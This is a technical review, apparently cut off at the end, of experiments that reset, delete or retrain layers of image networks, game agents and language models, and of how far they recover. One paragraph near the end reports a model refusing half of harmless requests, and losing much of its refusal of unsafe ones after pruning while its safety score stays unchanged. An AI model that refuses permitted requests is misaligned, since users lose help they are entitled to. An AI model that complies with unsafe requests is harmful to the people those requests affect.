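These means make the networks look somewhat more robust than they are. A ResNet has several stages that work at different image resolutions, and the means leave out the first block of each stage. Those blocks change the shape of the signal, so their skip connections can't pass it on unchanged. The final classifier and the layers before the first stage are also left out. Damage varies widely even among the remaining blocks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation is 5.36 points, larger than the average rise of 3.80, so some blocks must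 matter far more than average.

Zhang and colleagues trained most of these networks without weight decay or batch normalisation (a step that rescales each layer's signals). They repeated some experiments with both and still found a clear split between critical and robust layers.

Blocks that can each be reset alone with little harm can't necessarily all be reset together. When the team reset every such block in a deep ResNet at once, the network performed poorly. Resetting every other block worked much better, and with a careful choice, about half the layers could be reset at once. The team also trained networks in which all these blocks kept their random starting weights throughout training. ResNet-152 still reached 9.17% error on CIFAR-10, so the remaining layers can nearly solve that task by themselves if they are trained that way. After ordinary training, they depend on the blocks as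 a group, even though almost any one block can be reset with little harm.

### Why residual connections soften the damage

Residual connections carry the signal past a reset layer, so later layers still receive it, along with some random output from the reset layer. The signal can go through or around each block, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes, and half of them avoid any given block. This count gives an idea of how much of the signal gets past, though the output is an exact sum over routes only if the blocks are linear. Veit, Wilber and Belongie found in 2016 that they could delete or reorder some blocks of a trained ResNet without much loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite this work and suggest the same explanation for their own finding that residual blocks which tolerate being reset to their starting values also tolerate new random values. In those blocks the skip connection probably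 carries most of the signal.

The random material that a reset adds may also fade on its way to the output. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, tracked an error $e_t$ in the residual stream $h_t$ from layer to layer and measured how its relative size changes:

$$\rho_t = \left(\frac{\lVert e_{t+1}\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}\right)^2 \left(\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_{t+1}\rVert}\right)^2$$

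A $\rho$ below 1 means that the stream grows faster than the error. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the squared length of the stream grew 123-fold and the squared error about 31-fold, which gives $\rho = 0.25$. Every later transition in that model also shrank the relative error. In Qwen3-8B, however, only 18 of 35 transitions shrank it, and the rest left it the same or enlarged it.

### Finer measures of criticality

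A reset to the starting values tests a single point, and the route back to the trained weights carries more information. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, moved one module (a single convolutional or linear layer) along the straight line from its trained weights $\theta^F$ to its starting weights $\theta^0$ and added random noise on the way. Their measure for a module is

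$$\mu_{\epsilon} = \min_{0\le\alpha,\sigma\le1} \frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta^F-\theta^0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where the minimum covers only those $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ for which the average training error stays at or below $\epsilon$. Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the trained change that the module keeps, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise it tolerates at that point. Suppose two modules have both moved a distance of 10 during training. One still works with $\alpha = 0.1$ and noise of 0.5, so its criticality is at most $1/0.25 = 4$. If the best the other can manage is $\alpha = 0.8$ with noise of 0.1, its criticality is $64/0.01 = 6{,}400$.

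In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, most modules could be fully reset to their starting values with little harm to performance, but one convolution in the second stage was clearly critical. The pattern was similar for training loss, training error and test error. Resetting non-critical modules also left the network's internal activations similar to the original ones. This is some evidence that these resets preserved the network's computation as well as its performance, at least when a layer is reset to its own starting values.

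Neither distance from initialisation nor the singular values of a weight matrix distinguished critical modules from the others. *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* reports further counter-examples to measures based only on the weights. These failures are expected because networks have symmetries. Rescaling can change a layer's weights a great deal without changing the network's function, so one has to run the network on data to learn how much a layer matters.

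Accuracy can also miss changes that a reset causes. If there are only two labels and a reset lowers the probability of the right one from 0.9 to 0.6, the network's answer is still right. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, therefore measured the cosine distance between the probabilities before and after a reset, which is about 0.11 in this example. They drew fresh weights for single layers in fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same ImageNet images with different methods.

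No layer was unimportant in all fifty models. One convolution in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a model trained with an image-mixing method called PixMix. Architecture and dataset alone therefore don't determine which layers are critical. The random draw used for the reset also mattered. For a few layers in some models the standard error reached 45%, so a single reset can be misleading, and Gavrikov and colleagues averaged three draws.

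### Deleting and reordering layers in language models

Comparable experiments on language models mostly delete, skip or swap layers. Deleting a layer removes its contribution to the residual stream. Resetting it replaces that contribution with the output of random weights, which may do more damage than deletion unless the weights are small enough to keep the output close to zero.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.2. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, but removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

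Lad and colleagues think the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector. Without it, later layers receive a stream in a form that didn't occur in training. Basu and colleagues give another reason, based on their work on GPT-2 Small. The first layer dilutes errors in the embedding more strongly than any other layer does, but an error that arises inside the first layer enters the stream too late to be diluted this way.

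In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) tested whether the middle layers of Llama 2 and BERT all do the same computation. They didn't adjust any weights, apart from BERT's usual fine-tuning on its test tasks. Performance fell gradually when they skipped several middle layers or ran them in random order. Replacing those layers with copies of the centre layer did far more harm than skipping them. Middle layers apparently read from and write to the residual stream in a common format but compute different things, so a network that still works without one layer isn't necessarily getting the same computation from another.

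Basu and colleagues give the clearest single-layer figures. They use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which was 5.47 for the intact LLaMA-2-7B. They tested 31 layers by removing one at a time, and for 21 of them perplexity rose by less than 0.5. The smallest rise was 0.22, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.04.

Newer models tolerate the loss of some layers and not others. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose 24 layers alternate between ordinary attention and a linear kind that takes less compute. When they removed one layer at a time, accuracy fell most without attention layer 15 and second most without the first layer. In five other trials, they removed six random layers at once. Perplexity, originally 7.6, averaged about 350 in the four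 trials that kept the first layer and reached 204,370 in the one that removed it.

Deleting several layers at once shows the same pattern as resetting several layers together in ResNets. Basu and colleagues removed four layers from Qwen3.5-2B. Perplexity rose from about 13.5 to 33.4 with the best selection method they tried, and to 2,467 when they took the layers from the end. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens. The model kept 94% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the skipped layers were spaced apart, but only 40% when the selection allowed consecutive layers. Neighbouring layers seem to compensate for a missing layer only if they are still in place.

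Generating a long answer exposes more of the damage. In *SafeDepth* (2026), an intact Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 70.36% of the GSM8K problems. With eight of its 32 layers deleted, it solved 2.05% and got stuck repeating itself on almost every problem. The deleted layers had barely changed the direction of the residual stream, so small changes to the stream can still be essential. Perplexity can also rank two damaged models in the wrong order. Basu and colleagues made two versions of LLaMA-2-7B, each missing a different set of four layers, and the version with the better perplexity (7.92 against 8.45) had the lower average accuracy on four tasks (65.1% against 68.2%).

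### Self-repair

Later layers sometimes make up for a missing one immediately, with no change to any weight, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the main findings. One comes from a task in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Certain attention heads copy the name to the output. When experimenters disable them, a backup head becomes active, and other heads that normally suppress the name suppress it less.

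McGrath and colleagues found that when a whole layer of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, is deleted, other layers compensate. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs in that model normally lower the score of the leading token. Rushing and Nanda later traced part of such self-repair to a small number of neurons that lower that score less after a deletion, and part to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length.

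Normalisation can partly compensate for a deleted layer. Suppose two layers each add 3 to the stream in the direction of the right answer, and all the others together add 8 at right angles to it. The stream is $(6, 8)$ with length 10, so after division by its length the answer's share is 0.6. Deleting one of the two layers leaves $(3, 8)$, with length 8.54 and a share of 0.35. Dividing by the original length of 10 would have given 0.3, so normalisation restores about a sixth of the loss.

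Normalisation helps when a layer outputs nothing, but it hurts when a reset makes the layer add enough noise. If the layer now adds 6 in a random third direction, the stream is $(3, 8, 6)$ with length 10.44, and the answer's share drops to 0.29.

Other forms of compensation may also work less well after a reset. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks from an image model with disturbances of the same size in the same place that were unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not the size of the disturbance. Later layers may therefore replace some of what a reset layer used to supply without cancelling the random output it now adds.

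Self-repair also leaves less for the reset layer to relearn. If a backup head already supplies the right name, the loss gives the reset layer little training signal to start supplying it again.

### Small damage gives retraining little to work with

The loss after a reset limits how far retraining can move the layer. Under gradient flow with the other layers frozen, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The squared gradients over a whole run therefore add up to the total drop in loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance the weights travel in time $T$ satisfies

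$$\lVert W(T) - W_{\text{reset}}\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{T\,\big(L(W_{\text{reset}}) - L(W(T))\big)}$$

The most dispensable layer of LLaMA-2-7B lowers the loss by roughly 0.04. If retraining a reset layer lowers the loss by only that much, the layer can move at most a tenth as far as one whose retraining lowers it by 4 in the same time. A short run therefore can't return the layer to its original weights if the new random weights are far from them.

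The bound has exceptions. Retraining may push the loss below its original level, which allows more movement. Adam rescales its steps, so it can move weights far even when gradients are small. But where the loss is nearly flat, nothing directs that movement towards the original function.

A layer can pass a test for recovery before any retraining. When *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* added noise to single layers, perplexity fell below its original value of 22.60 in three cases. Two of these layers, with perplexities of 19.4 and 18.5, met the experiment's own criterion for recovery without any training. The test text was only ten sentences long, so the improvement may be a fluke, but many of the ResNet blocks above would also pass a recovery test as soon as they were reset. If the criterion were an error within half a point of the original, the average block of ResNet-152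 on CIFAR-10 would pass.

If performance recovers quickly after a robust layer is reset, that is therefore weak evidence that the layer has relearned its function. A critical layer is a stricter test. If resetting the first layer of a language model ruins its predictions and everything else stays frozen during retraining, the score can't recover until that layer computes something useful again, though it may do so differently from the original.

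## How far retraining restores performance

Joint retraining usually restores a reset network's original score, while frozen retraining often restores only part of it. This pattern first appeared in a control experiment. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured how well layers trained on one set of images work on another. The control reused layers on the same images they had been trained on.

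### Keeping the lower layers and relearning the rest

Yosinski and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs into two halves of about 645,000 images each. An eight-layer network they trained on one half labelled 62.5% of unseen images correctly. For each $n$ from 1 to 7, they then kept the network's first $n$ layers, gave the layers above new random weights, and trained on the same half for another 450,000 batches. They ran one version with the kept layers frozen and another with all layers trainable.

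When retraining could change every layer, accuracy returned to about its original level no matter how many layers the network had kept. When the kept layers were frozen, networks that kept one or two layers did as well as the original. Those that kept three to six did worse, with the largest drops at four and five, and the network that kept seven nearly matched the original.

The original upper layers had reached 62.5% using exactly these frozen features, so weights that restore the score exist, but retraining didn't reach them. Missing information in the frozen layers therefore can't explain the drop. Yosinski and colleagues attribute it to "fragile co-adaptation", meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other in a complicated way during the first run, and retraining the upper layers alone couldn't recover that arrangement. The small ReLU network in the first section failed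 in a similar way after a bad random draw.

On their account, cuts near either end of the network reduce accuracy less than cuts in the middle. The first two layers detect edges, colour blobs and other simple features that work with almost any upper layers. After a cut near the top, only one or two layers have to be relearned, which gradient descent can do. However, accuracy was measured on unseen images, so part of the drop in the middle could come from poorer generalisation rather than a failure to fit the training set.

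Only $n = 7$ resets a single layer, the final classifier. The layers below it are frozen, so its loss is convex and, in theory, retraining should restore nearly all of the original performance. Every other cut resets two to seven layers and leaves no trained layer above them. These new layers can pass information to each other in any format, whereas a single reset layer in the middle of a network has to work with the trained layers on both sides.

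The transfer runs in the same study show that a network can regain its accuracy and still be affected by its earlier training. When the kept layers came from a network trained on the other half of the classes, and training then updated all the layers, accuracy ended 1.6% above the original on average. Networks that restarted from their own lower layers showed no such gain, so the effect of the other images had lasted through 450,000 batches of further training.

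*NoT* (2025), which presents a method for making networks forget some of their training data, repeated the $n = 1$ case on newer designs with one change. It flipped the sign of every weight in the first layer, froze that layer, then reset and retrained all the others. A small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (where the flipped layer was the one that converts image patches into vectors) all did about as well as networks trained from scratch. The paper treats it as obvious that the same would hold for any layer that keeps its original sign, since the layer comes from a network that already works. The middle cuts of 2014 are a reason for doubt, because training there missed a solution known to exist. But those cuts froze three or more layers together, and *NoT* makes its claim about one.

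Language models show signs of co-adaptation too. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compares a text encoder trained only to fill in masked words with a version that also spent a period training to predict the next word. Copying the second version's lower layers into the first produced worse representations than either version had on its own. The combined model was not retrained, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would have repaired the mismatch.

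### Putting a price on a missing layer

Yosinski and colleagues measured where accuracy ended up. Martic and colleagues measured how long recovery took, since that determines how secure their model-sharing scheme is. Let $C_T(\ell)$ be the number of steps that the original training procedure $T$ needed before the test loss first fell to $\ell$, and let $C'_{T'}(\ell)$ be the number that a retraining procedure $T'$ needs after the reset. Their measure of hardness is

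$$\text{hardness}(\alpha) = \inf_{T'}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C'_{T'}(\ell_\alpha)}{C_T(\ell_\alpha)}\right], \qquad \ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell^* + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta_0)$$

Here $L(\theta_0)$ is the loss of the untrained network, $\ell^*$ is the best loss of the whole first run, and $\alpha$ is the share of the improvement from $L(\theta_0)$ to $\ell^*$ that retraining has to regain. For image networks, the loss in this formula is the error rate on test images. If the untrained network has an error rate of 99.9% and the best trained one has 40%, then $\alpha = 0.9$ means an error rate of 46% and $\alpha = 0.5$ means 70%. A network that has regained 90% of the improvement may therefore still be clearly worse than the original.

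The expectation averages over random seeds. The infimum stands for the fastest possible retraining procedure, which experiments can't identify, so the measured values are upper bounds. Hardness can't exceed 1, because it is always possible to train a new network from scratch, and no value in the paper's tables does. A value of 1 for a particular procedure means that it was no faster than starting over. At $\alpha = 1$, it probably means that the run ended without matching the original.

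Hardness is the number of steps retraining takes to reach a performance threshold, divided by the number the original run took to reach the same threshold. If the original run took 10,000 steps to make half its progress and 100,000 to finish, a retraining run that reaches those two points after 5,000 and 40,000 steps has a hardness of 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.4 at the end.

Besides joint and frozen retraining, Martic and colleagues tried replacing the missing layer of one game-playing agent with a larger one. This worked less well, and the agent often never regained full performance. Drawing the new weights from other standard distributions made no significant difference.

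### Image networks

They reset seven of the eight layers of AlexNet, one at a time, and six parts of ResNet-50. Joint retraining regained AlexNet's full performance at an average hardness of 0.39 to 0.42 for six of the layers. For the first layer, the average was 0.59, but the median of the three seeds was 0.39 and the highest was 1.00, so one run apparently failed while the other two had scores similar to those of the other layers. Frozen retraining scored 1.00 for every layer.

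The results for ResNet-50 have the same split at full performance and a very different one just below it.

| Reset part of ResNet-50 | Weights | Joint, 90% of progress | Frozen, 90% of progress | Joint, full | Frozen, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 9,536 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| First block of stage 1 | 75,008 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| First block of stage 2 | 379,392 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
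| First block of stage 3 | 1,512,448 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| First block of stage 4 | 6,039,552 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Final classifier | 2,048,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

With everything else frozen, the reset part regained 90% of the progress with 2 to 15% of the original training, but it never regained the rest. These resets were demanding because Martic and colleagues also reset the learned weights in the skip connection of each stage's first block. When they left the skip connection of the stage 4 block intact, joint hardness at the 90% threshold fell from 0.40 to 0.19. They couldn't explain why that block was so slow under joint retraining, but it was slow in every run.

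Frozen retraining missed the last 10% even for the final classifier, whose frozen hardness was still 1.00. Bad local minima can't have trapped this layer, because its loss is convex. One possible reason is that the threshold is very strict. A run has to match the best test error of the entire first run, so a shortfall of a tenth of a point counts as failure, and directions in which the activations vary only slightly take a very long time to converge.

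Another likely reason is that the network was still improving when its first run ended. The paper reports training on 60,000 batches of 64 images, about three passes over ImageNet, whereas Yosinski and colleagues made about 180 passes over their half of it. (If 64 was the batch size on each of several machines, the number of passes would be higher.) Joint retraining, unlike frozen retraining, lets all the layers keep improving, so the others can make up for a reset layer that is slightly worse than the old one. A fair comparison would also need the original network to be trained for the same extra time without a reset.

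AlexNet's frozen runs did much worse. Even at 80% of the progress, their hardness was 1.00 for all seven layers. At 50%, it was still 1.00 for the first layer and ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 for the others. Martic and colleagues conclude that residual networks are easier to complete, and suggest this is because these networks spread their features over many layers. But the two networks also had different retraining schedules, which may matter as much as the architecture.

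### How much of the cost is the learning-rate schedule?

Training on images usually starts with a high learning rate, meaning large steps, and lowers it abruptly a few times. Large steps keep the weights bouncing around a low region of the loss landscape. Each cut in the rate lets them settle lower, and the error typically drops sharply. The error can therefore plateau for thousands of batches more because of the schedule than because of what the network still has to learn.

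Here are the points at which Martic and colleagues cut the rate:

| Network | Original run | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60,000, 90,000 and 105,000 batches | 30,000, 45,000 and 72,500 batches |
| ResNet-50 | 30,000 and 45,000 batches | 20,000 batches |

Joint retraining of AlexNet had a hardness of exactly 0.5 at the 90% threshold for all seven layers and every seed. This equals the ratio of the first cuts, 30,000 to 60,000, so the original and retrained networks probably both crossed the threshold just after their first cut.

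Full recovery fits the same pattern. If AlexNet first reached its best error in the last stage of the original run, between 105,000 and 120,000 batches, and regained it just after the retraining cut at 45,000, its hardness would be between 0.38 and 0.43. The measured values, excluding the one failed run, are between 0.38 and 0.45. If ResNet-50 first reached its best error between 45,000 and 60,000 batches and regained it just after the cut at 20,000, its hardness would be between 0.33 and 0.44. The measured values are between 0.34 and 0.38.

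The figure of 35 to 40% of the original training probably reflects mainly when Martic and colleagues lowered the learning rate. They don't draw this inference, which comes from their schedules, but they do say they used a faster schedule for retraining because it performed better. Lowering the rate earlier might have reduced the retraining needed even further, which would make a missing layer weaker protection for a model.

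The inference also changes how to read ResNet-50's small performance losses at 90%. Retraining began at a learning rate of 0.01, which the original run reached only after 30,000 batches at 0.1. If the original run couldn't make that much progress until its first learning-rate cut, then the retrained network skipped the plateau before it. AlexNet's retraining, by contrast, started at the full original rate.

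Learning-rate cuts also weaken the conclusion that a layer's size hardly matters. At full performance, a layer of 9,536 weights needed about as much retraining as a block of six million, but the amounts would be equal anyway if both had to wait for the same cut. At the 90% threshold, the joint-retraining figures in the ResNet-50 table rise consistently with size, from 0.04 for the smallest part to 0.40 for the largest. Depth may be the real cause, since the larger parts are mostly the later ones. AlexNet shows no such trend at 80% of the progress. Its first layer (about 35,000 weights) had a hardness of 0.21 and its largest layer (17 million) 0.23, while the fifth convolution (885,000) had only 0.08. Martic and colleagues also built a smaller and a larger AlexNet, with about 7 and 55 million weights, and found no significant difference between them.

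In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) damaged a layer of VGG-19, another image network, without resetting it. They set a quarter of the filters in one important layer to zero, froze the layers above it, retrained the network, and repeated this with further random filters. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single round of recovery training, even with up to 80% of the layer's filters disabled. This recovery must have come from the surviving filters and the other trainable layers, so a recovered score is not necessarily due to the damaged part.

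### Game-playing agents

Martic and colleagues ran the same test on three agents that learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow learned Atari games, with a separate network for each game. IMPALA used a single network to learn 28 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. Each range below covers the averages for the layers they reset.

| Agent | Joint, full performance | Frozen, full performance |
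|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.11–0.94 | 0.26–0.68 |
| Rainbow, old replay buffer kept | 0.38–0.51 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Rainbow, replay buffer emptied | 0.70–0.71 | 0.87–1.00 |
| IMPALA | 0.39–0.52 | 0.48–0.71 |

Unlike the image networks, the agents often regained full performance with the other layers frozen. For A3C's first two layers, frozen retraining was even faster than unfrozen retraining (0.68 against 0.94 for the first layer, and 0.48 against 0.65 for the second). The paper's text says this advantage occurs in the upper layers, but its tables show it in these two.

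Martic and colleagues offer a reason why low layers are hard to replace. A random first layer passes garbled input to every layer above it, so the gradients for those upper layers may be wrong and slow down training. If so, the first steps of joint retraining would damage upper-layer weights that were fine, and freezing those layers prevents this. At half the progress, the first layer's hardness was 0.45 with the upper layers frozen and 1.00 with joint retraining.

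The frozen A3C runs are also the study's best evidence that a reset layer can return to something like its original function. Because the upper layers can't adapt, the reset first layer has to supply features they can already use. Martic and colleagues recorded only scores, so it is unknown how closely the retrained layer's outputs matched the original ones.

One of the A3C results shows how noisy the measure is. The network ends in a policy head, which chooses the agent's moves, and a value head, which estimates future reward and is used only for learning. Resetting the value head and freezing everything else should therefore leave the agent's play unchanged throughout retraining. The value head's hardness at full performance should then be close to zero, but the table gives 0.26. The agent probably had to play for a while before its fluctuating score happened to match the best score of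 the first run. The frozen results for A3C's other upper layers, 0.39 to 0.43, may include much of the same waiting time.

Rainbow's second convolution was harder to retrain without the agent's old training data. Rainbow stores its latest million moves and their outcomes in a replay buffer and learns from samples of it. Joint retraining of the second convolution had a hardness of 0.38 with the old buffer in place and 0.70 after the experimenters emptied it.

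A Rainbow agent learns from its own play. With a random layer it plays badly, so it rarely reaches the later parts of a game, where its lost skills would matter. The old replay buffer holds moves from the fully trained agent, so the reset layer can learn from good play before the agent can play well itself. Martic and colleagues add that a reset may make exploration harder than for an untrained network.

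The buffer can only help at the start, because new moves replace the old ones. After a million moves, a fifth of the five million in a full run, none of the original agent's moves would be left. Until then, the reset layer trains on the kinds of situation that shaped the original layer, which might bring it closer to the original function as well as speeding up its retraining. Nobody has compared how close the layer gets to the original function under the two buffer conditions.

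Martic and colleagues judge that agents are harder to complete overall than image classifiers. That holds for Rainbow on average, for IMPALA and for A3C's first two layers, but A3C's policy and value heads needed less retraining, in relative terms (0.29 and 0.11), than any layer of the image networks. IMPALA's results varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations up to 0.26.

### Resetting layers of language models

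Tamkin and colleagues reset each of BERT's twelve layers in turn and then trained the whole model on three new tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Resetting a single layer made little difference to the final scores, except for the first layer on the grammar task.

They give two possible explanations. The layers may hold redundant information, so the others can compensate for the reset one. Or the trained neighbouring layers may form an "interface" that fixes the reset layer's input and the output it should produce, which would make its function easier to learn. The second explanation implies that the layer learns something like its original function, while the first doesn't require it to learn anything.

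The training settings support the redundancy explanation. With 5,000 examples, batches of eight and three passes through the data, each run had 1,875 steps. The optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. The learning rate was 0.00002, so no weight could move much more than 0.04 in total. Most would have moved less, because few weights move in the same direction at every step. The random starting values had a standard deviation of 0.02, so by this estimate the reset layer was probably still close to its random starting point. In tests that reset several layers, a learning rate five times higher for those layers made the results more variable without improving them.

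The study's other experiments show that this redundancy has limits. Resetting three consecutive layers lowered the scores, and which three mattered most depended on the task. For question answering, the damage came almost entirely from the first four layers. Models whose trained layers were shuffled before fine-tuning did little better, on average, than models that started from random weights. BERT therefore depends on its layers working together in order, even though it can spare almost any one of them. The skip connections also can't bypass a reset layer completely, because BERT normalises the sum of the layer's input and output, and the reset includes that normalisation.

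Fadlon and Bar (2026) extended this approach to newer models that generate text in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?* They reset the top layers of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, varying the number from none to all, and fine-tuned each version. The new weights had the same spread as the trained ones. These are true resets, but most of the runs replace several layers at once, and like the BERT experiments, they test the models on new tasks.

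On text tasks such as judging reviews, keeping each additional trained layer generally raised the score a little. On tables written out as sentences, used for tasks such as predicting whether a person has heart disease, keeping the first one or two trained layers was often enough to match the full model. Even models with entirely random transformer layers came close to the full model when they had all the training data. With only 128 to 512 training examples, the trained layers gave a modest advantage.

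These tables are an extreme case of a network performing well without its reset layers recovering their original function. If a task is easy enough to learn from scratch, a good score after a reset is almost no evidence of what the reset layers used to compute. A task the network can do only with its original training is a much better test of recovery.

### Training one layer by itself

Frozen retraining assumes that a single layer can make a large difference while the rest of the network stands still. Recent work on reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards for good answers, supports this. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Is One Layer Enough?*, the researchers trained one transformer layer at a time and compared the result with training them all. They define a layer's contribution as the share of the full improvement that it achieves alone:

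$$\text{contribution}_k = \frac{\text{score}(\text{only layer } k \text{ trained}) - \text{score}(\text{start})}{\text{score}(\text{all layers trained}) - \text{score}(\text{start})}$$

If a model scores 50% at the start, 70% after full training and 68% after training only one layer, that layer's contribution is 0.9, its share of the full gain. Across seven Qwen models and three training algorithms, training a single layer could often achieve most of the full gain and sometimes exceeded it. Layers in the middle of the network contributed the most, and those near the input and output contributed much less. The ranking of layers was similar for mathematics, programming and agentic tasks.

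Each layer in this experiment started from its trained weights, in a model that already worked, so a small adjustment may have been enough. The results therefore don't show whether a layer can be rebuilt from random weights. The ranking also doesn't match how much damage removing each layer does, so a layer can be essential without being a good place to learn something new. Removing the first layer of a language model usually destroys its performance, yet layers near the input contributed little to the gains from reinforcement learning.

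Freezing can also help, as it did in A3C's first layers. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese text, without resetting any weights. The model averaged 29.4% on a multiple-choice test when they trained only the lower half of its layers, 25.4% when they trained only the upper half, and 26.6% when they trained all of them. Guessing gives 25%, so these differences are weak evidence about any of the three methods.

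### Removing layers and retraining

Much recent work removes layers permanently and trains the rest, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A removed layer can't relearn anything, so any recovered performance must come from the remaining layers. This makes removal a useful control for reset experiments. If a network recovers as well with a layer removed as with that layer reset, its recovery is not evidence that the reset layer does anything.

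In a small test of this kind, *No Free Swap* (2026) removed one or three of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and then trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, in the attention layers. Training took 200 steps of 128 tokens each. The intact model received the same training as a control, and its perplexity on the test text fell from 23.5 to 17.3 because it too had adapted to that kind of text.

In a made-up example, removing a layer raises perplexity from 23.5 to 33.5, and training then lowers it to 21.3. The same training brings the intact model to 17.3, so 4 points of the original 10-point gap remain and the net recovery is 60%. Without the intact model as a control, the recovery would look more than complete, because 21.3 is below 23.5. In the actual experiment, the net recovery was 60% after removing one layer and 48% after removing three. Reset experiments that retrain all the weights need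 the same control.

A linear map can sometimes replace missing layers well. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, fitted such a map without retraining the model, and evaluated about 53,000 shortened models from four families with and without this repair. Without the repair, the best layers to remove were spread out, which is consistent with the skipping experiments in the previous section. When the repair was used, it was best to remove a single block of neighbouring layers, apparently because the linear map can absorb the interactions among them. Methods that ignored the repair when choosing layers missed the best repaired result by up to 189%. The damage just after a removal is a poor guide to how much a repair can restore, and the same could be true of resets.

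Longer retraining restores some abilities much better than others. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between two and seven blocks from four small language models. They then retrained the models, with adapters in every remaining block, on answers that the intact models had written. The table shows scores just after the removal, after one million tokens of retraining, and after 4.48 million, each as a fraction of the intact model's score. Function calling means producing a correct request to an outside program.

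| Model | Blocks removed | Function calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 → 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.07 → 0.38 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 → 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.21 → 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 → 0.93 → 0.77 | 0.06 → 0.15 → 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 → 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.02 → 0.21 → 0.37 |

Both abilities collapsed, but function calling recovered much faster than mathematics. One reason may be that much of the failure was in the format, which is quick to relearn. After the removal, a program could read only 6% of Llama's attempted function calls. Mathematics was still improving when training ended, and short trial runs were a very poor guide to how far it would recover. A brief retraining run that stalls therefore doesn't prove that an ability is permanently lost. The training data closely resembled the tests, so recovery on other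 tasks may be lower.

As in the image networks, recovery depended on which weights could change. When Dhoka and colleagues trained only the last three blocks, average recovery was about the same for Llama but 0.05 to 0.18 lower for the other three models.

Larger models show the same difficulty with reasoning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained the shortened models on answers from the intact versions. A shortened Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% of its performance on tasks that require a written answer.

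Shrestha and colleagues then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems, the most favourable setting for that test. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4% intact, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, against 46.1% intact. Much longer training may not close the gap. A published Llama model with half its layers removed was trained on about 94 billion tokens, and after further fine-tuning it still reached only 49% of the original model's GSM8K score. They call this case only suggestive, because its developers chose the layers and the data differently.

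A reset network could in principle regain all the performance that these shortened networks did not, because it still has all its layers to compute with. If a reset model recovered its mathematical ability where a shortened one couldn't, that would be good evidence that the reset layer had learned something useful. None of these studies compared the two directly.

A score can also recover almost completely while the model's behaviour changes. In experiments by Dhoka and colleagues, the intact Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Their safety score averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, so the model scored 73%. After they removed seven blocks and retrained the model on data with no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones, and scored 72%.

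## How to tell whether the retrained layer computes the same function

No study published by December 2026 appears to have reset one layer of a language model, retrained it and compared its outputs with the original layer's on the same inputs. The available evidence comes from experiments that leave out part of this test.

### The nearest experiments

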